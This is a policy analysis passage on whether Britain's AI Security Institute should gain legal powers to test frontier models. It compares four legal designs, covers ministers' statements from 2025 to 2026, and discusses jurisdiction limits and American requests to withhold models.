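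In March 2025 an MP asked about the merits of giving the institute regulatory powers, including enforcement. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that the government intended to legislate on the most powerful systems and would consult the public "in due course", as Parallel Parliament records. In July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied, under the heading "AI Security Institute", that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". She did not mention the institute, a law or a consultation. In October a peer asked whether the institute would gain "binding regulatory functions", and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer under the same heading.

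Regulation at the point of use does not address dangerous abilities that a model has before anyone uses it. Both ministers wrote of "most" AI systems, which left room for exceptions, but neither said whether frontier models were among them. Access to unreleased models had improved since 2024, which might have justified dropping the law, but neither minister made that argument.

On 16 July 2026 a peer pointed out in the Lords that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and asked when regulation would come. The minister, who was there to promote a bill on regulation for growth, replied that "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief.

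Ministers sounded more open to a law after that summer's incidents with AI agents. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* quotes Kanishka Narayan telling Reuters in early August that if regulation looked like a useful way of getting models tested, "of course, we will look at it". He said he did not want to spend his time "obsessing only with the mechanism". He did not say what would have to happen before the government legislated, whereas the Conservatives had published a list of conditions in 2024.

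In his statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving agents. He also announced a review of whether cyber security rules should cover autonomous systems in more detail. Later that month Liam Byrne of the BIST Committee asked about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, which suggests that Byrne had heard otherwise. His reply did not rule any option in or out.

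In October Narayan prepared a speech saying that the leading companies could not be left to regulate themselves. By Butcher's account, the amendments Narayan planned to announce would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The companies whose models make such attacks possible would have no new duties.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham put international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office announcement included only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so testing would stay voluntary. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has since rejected compulsory testing.

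### Four designs

Ministers could keep the present system or choose among several kinds of law. Claims about how a law would affect hiring and what companies are willing to share are predictions, since Britain has tried only voluntary access.

| Design | Who could compel what | Penalty for refusing a model | Likely effect on hiring | Likely effect on companies' candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nobody could compel a developer | Bad publicity, if ministers disclose the refusal | None | Good while relations are good |
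| Statutory footing without powers | Parliament could make the institute report, but nobody could compel a developer | Bad publicity, more reliably | Slightly helpful | Little change |
| Right of access held by the institute | The institute could demand a model in a set form by a set date | A fine or a bar on sale in Britain | Uncertain | Probably worse beyond what the law requires |
| Separate regulator using the institute's tests | The regulator could demand a test and restrict a release | A fine, conditions on release or a bar on sale | Little change at the institute, but the regulator would need testers too | Depends on what the institute has to pass on |

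#### Voluntary access

Ministers have ways to press developers under the present system that they have not used. They could name companies that refuse testing. They could also use the government's buying power. A peer in July's Lords exchange said the government had committed to spending £3 billion on AI for its own purposes, and ministers could probably make AISI testing a condition of receiving any of that money without passing an Act. This would work only on companies that care about British government business, and departments might have to do without the best product.

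#### A statutory footing without powers

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a Tony Blair Institute paper by the think tank's staff and outside academics, argues for this design. Written two months after the King's Speech, while the government was drafting its bill, the paper says Parliament should make AISI an independent technical body that would improve the science of testing, promote common international standards, and support other organisations that check developers' models and safety practices. AISI would publish which developers were complying with the rules but would not punish those that were not.

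The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who gives statutory guidance on the use of health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. The paper also warned of what happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had intended to make independent but never did. It concluded that this made the centre less effective. The warning still applies, because two years later ministers moved AISI to the Cabinet Office without needing a vote.

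Independence might help the institute recruit scientists, who would have less reason to fear losing their jobs in the next reshuffle, but it would not close the pay gap with AI companies. Developers would deal with the same people as before, though they might speak more carefully to a body that had to report on their compliance.

This design would mainly reduce secrecy. Parliament could pass a law requiring yearly totals of the models the institute requested and received. But the institute still could not obtain any model that a developer wanted to withhold.

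#### A right of access for the institute

The campaign group ControlAI wants to go further than access and make AISI an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute thought this would destroy the trust that AISI's work depends on. It argued this mainly by comparing AISI with respected technical bodies that do not regulate, such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

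Parliament could also give AISI a right to see models but no other new powers. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, shows that a body can have powers of access without becoming a regulator. Its inspectors can require people to give evidence and can seize wreckage, but their job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The law also restricts the release of what witnesses tell them. Airlines have strong reasons to cooperate, and their aircraft and crews are physically within reach, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI companies would cooperate as well.

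A law can require a company to supply a model, a version without safeguards, a set of documents and a fixed number of weeks for testing, but it can't require an engineer to ring a friend at the institute and mention that something odd happened in training. If companies did only what the law required, AISI would lose this informal information. That would do least damage to the cyber testing for which the institute is best known, because testers mainly need the model and enough time with it to find out whether it can break into a network. It would do more damage to AISI's ability to judge whether a company's own monitoring works, which depends much more on frank conversations.

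Legal powers could make hiring harder or easier. Staff would have to keep records that could survive a legal challenge, and ministers would probably want longer waiting periods before a tester could join a company. Both would put off some researchers who have already accepted lower pay. Others might be keener to work for an institute that companies could not ignore.

A right of access also needs a definition of the models it covers. The Tony Blair Institute compared three: the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations used in training, an American threshold of 10^26, and a training cost of $100 million in a Californian bill. It noted that small models can be dangerous too and that training may get cheaper. It proposed that experts update a combination of measures, so that Parliament would not have to pass a new Act for each change.

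#### A separate regulator

The Tony Blair Institute thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary but would probably take several years to set up. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties using AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. That would be quicker, but a minister deciding whether to penalise a company could have a conflict of interest if they were also asking it to build a data centre.

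Funding would also be a problem. The paper contrasted £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade with £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. A regulator with a budget of that size could not employ its own staff to test frontier models and would have to rely on the institute's.

Whether companies stayed candid with AISI would then depend on what it had to hand over to the regulator. One way to protect candour would be to share the results of formal tests but not those of joint research. This would need an exception for immediate danger to the public, and companies would argue about when it applied.

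In theory, this is the best of the three legal designs, because that separation keeps release decisions away from the scientists and lets somebody act on a bad result. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and AISI would still need the statutory protection described in the Tony Blair Institute's paper.

### What the developers want

Developers have said more clearly who should lead testing than what they would accept from Britain. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led global framework for testing frontier models, according to ITPro. That is support for common tests but not for a British right to run them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", which also falls short of agreeing to a British access law.

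Jack Clark of Anthropic and staff from Microsoft and Meta contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, though its editors warned that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. The paper's firm opposition to turning AISI into a regulator may partly reflect what companies prefer. But the paper also said that voluntary codes in other industries were often ignored when nobody monitored or enforced them, and it called for the bill to include some enforcement powers. It is therefore poor evidence that any law would make developers stop cooperating.

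### Where British law stops

Parliament can make rules for anyone who sells or uses AI in Britain. It could ban a developer from offering a model to British customers until AISI had tested it, fine the developer's British subsidiary, and let officials inspect models running in British data centres.

A model held in the United States is much harder to reach. British officials can't enter a Californian data centre, and a British court order would have little effect unless the company had business or assets in the UK to lose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called foreign developers "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which is slightly too strong for companies with British offices and customers but correct for models held abroad.

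A law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London. DeepMind has the best early record of sharing models, but it could therefore face the strictest enforcement and would have a reason to move sensitive work abroad. A Chinese developer with no British office could ignore the law and post an open-weight model online. Ministers could forbid British companies to use the model until AISI had tested it, and most large ones would obey, but criminals would not.

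The Tony Blair Institute thought that fining companies had limited effect on their behaviour, and that penalising them by delaying or restricting a model only in Britain would "do little to improve AI safety". If Britain barred a model that was good at finding software weaknesses, an attacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital, but the hospital's security staff could not use it to find those weaknesses first. The Tony Blair Institute also feared that if Britain demanded deep access, less trustworthy governments would demand the same and developers' secrets would be more likely to leak.

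Blocking models would also have an economic cost. The BIST Committee cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Blocking one model for a few weeks would cost a tiny fraction of that, but a reputation for blocking models could cost more, because companies might start launching in Britain last.

These are good reasons to use a bar on sale rarely, but weaker reasons not to have one, because the threat of losing British customers may be enough to make a company send its model on time. The threat is most likely to work when the developer is free to share the model but would rather not spend the time, which may explain some of the late or rushed tests since 2024.

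### The American request under each design

A harder case is the White House's request in September 2026 that American companies keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House could make the same request about a model that a company planned to sell in Britain.

Under voluntary access, the company has good reason to agree, because it needs the administration's goodwill and would break no British law by agreeing. British ministers can only negotiate, as they did last time.

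A statutory footing would not get AISI the model either, but it could require AISI to tell Parliament when it had asked for a model and not received it. MPs would then learn of the problem from the institute instead of a newspaper, and the date of the refusal would be on record. Ministers might dislike this, because a private request to Washington is easier to withdraw than one Parliament is already debating.

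If AISI had a right of access, the company would have to weigh a British legal duty against an informal American request. A company that wanted to cooperate with AISI could tell the White House that British law gave it no choice, and this is where the law would be most useful against foreign pressure. But the American government can turn a request into an order very quickly, as it did with Anthropic in June. The company could not then obey both governments. It would almost certainly obey Washington, which has much more power over it, and either delay the British launch or pay the fine. AISI would still not have the model, and British customers might not either.

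September's case makes a bar on sale look weaker still. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a threat to stop British sales would have cost it nothing. Britain would have had to threaten to bar Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. A law could allow this by covering all versions of a model together. But if Britain had carried out the threat, British users would have lost Fable 5.1 because of a dispute over a version they couldn't use.

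A separate regulator could avoid the conflict by accepting American test results. The Tony Blair Institute recommended something similar in 2024, proposing that Britain not repeat safety tests done in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The United States took part in both summits. If American officials shared a full set of results, the regulator could let the model go on sale while AISI waited to test it. Britain would keep the product but, for a time, give up the independent knowledge that ministers consider the institute's main value. The regulator would also have less room to bargain than ministers, who can offer Washington something else it wants in exchange for access.

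Under all four designs, any formal procedure might have been too slow, because the disruption lasted only a few weeks and a developer could easily spend that long appealing against a penalty. A British law would therefore have given ministers more leverage in September, but it would not have guaranteed the result.

### Dependence on the United States

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) asked instead why Britain was so easy to cut off. It was published on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its export order on Anthropic's models. The report covered science and technology in general, including quantum computing and space, and the order gave the MPs a recent example of an ally withdrawing something important. They wrote that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers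 warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

The government's answer to dependence is what the report calls sovereignty as leverage. The idea is that Britain need not own every part of a technology, from chips to finished models, if it is strong enough in one part that other countries need its help. Computer Weekly reports that the committee used the American restrictions to show the weakness of this approach. AISI is a good example to judge the approach by, because its skill in testing is one of the few things Britain can offer the leading AI companies. That skill did not stop the White House from asking those companies to withhold models in September. It may have helped ministers get the request withdrawn in October, though there is no direct evidence of this.

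The committee wanted an overall plan for technology sovereignty and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, asked ministers to explain how they would balance home-grown capability, reliance on trusted partners and membership of wider alliances. Keir Starmer, the outgoing Prime Minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies Britain needed to invest in, saying it would reveal weaknesses to hostile states. The MPs replied that secrecy was probably hiding little from Russia or China and was keeping British companies uninformed, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). They suggested sharing sensitive details privately with the Intelligence and Security Committee.

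Chi Onwurah told the Commons that the Secretary of State had named frontier models, chips and computing power as areas where she wanted British capability (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*). A British frontier model would be fully subject to British law, but building a competitive one would take years and a lot of money. More computing power in Britain would help sooner if American developers ran their models on it, although the US government could still direct those developers.

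Britain would hurt itself by blocking a supplier because it has few other models to turn to, which makes its threats less believable. This supports Reynolds's caution about legislation. But Britain had no frontier AI law in June or September, and the American government restricted its access anyway. Holding back from legislation has not secured Britain's access, though a law might still make things worse.

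### Facts and acceptable risks

Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has established yet:

- whether developers would tell AISI less if they had to give it their models;
- whether a large developer would leave the British market to avoid a test of two or three weeks;
- whether the White House would respond to a British law with new restrictions or simply accept it;
- whether AISI would lose scientists if it gained powers.

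Europe may soon provide evidence on the first two. Parts of the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026 require testing of models, according to ITPro. If European officials now receive models later than AISI does, or in a worse state, ministers will have an example of a law that made access worse, which they currently lack. The comparison will be imperfect, because the American government may treat the EU and Britain differently for other reasons.

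The White House's reaction is harder to predict. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, but in October The Straits Times published a Reuters report that his position appeared to be shifting.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a compulsory test delayed the British release of each major model by three weeks and prevented one serious cyber-attack every few years. A hospital that had suffered such an attack might think the delay worth it, while a small software company competing with American rivals might not. Reynolds gives more weight to the danger of losing foreign technology, and the BIST Committee to the danger of a company releasing a model against official advice.

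Narayan is willing to look at regulation if it becomes necessary. Parliament would then need to know how many models AISI had missed, received late or tested in a hurry, and ministers would have to decide how many would justify regulation. So far ministers have published neither figure.
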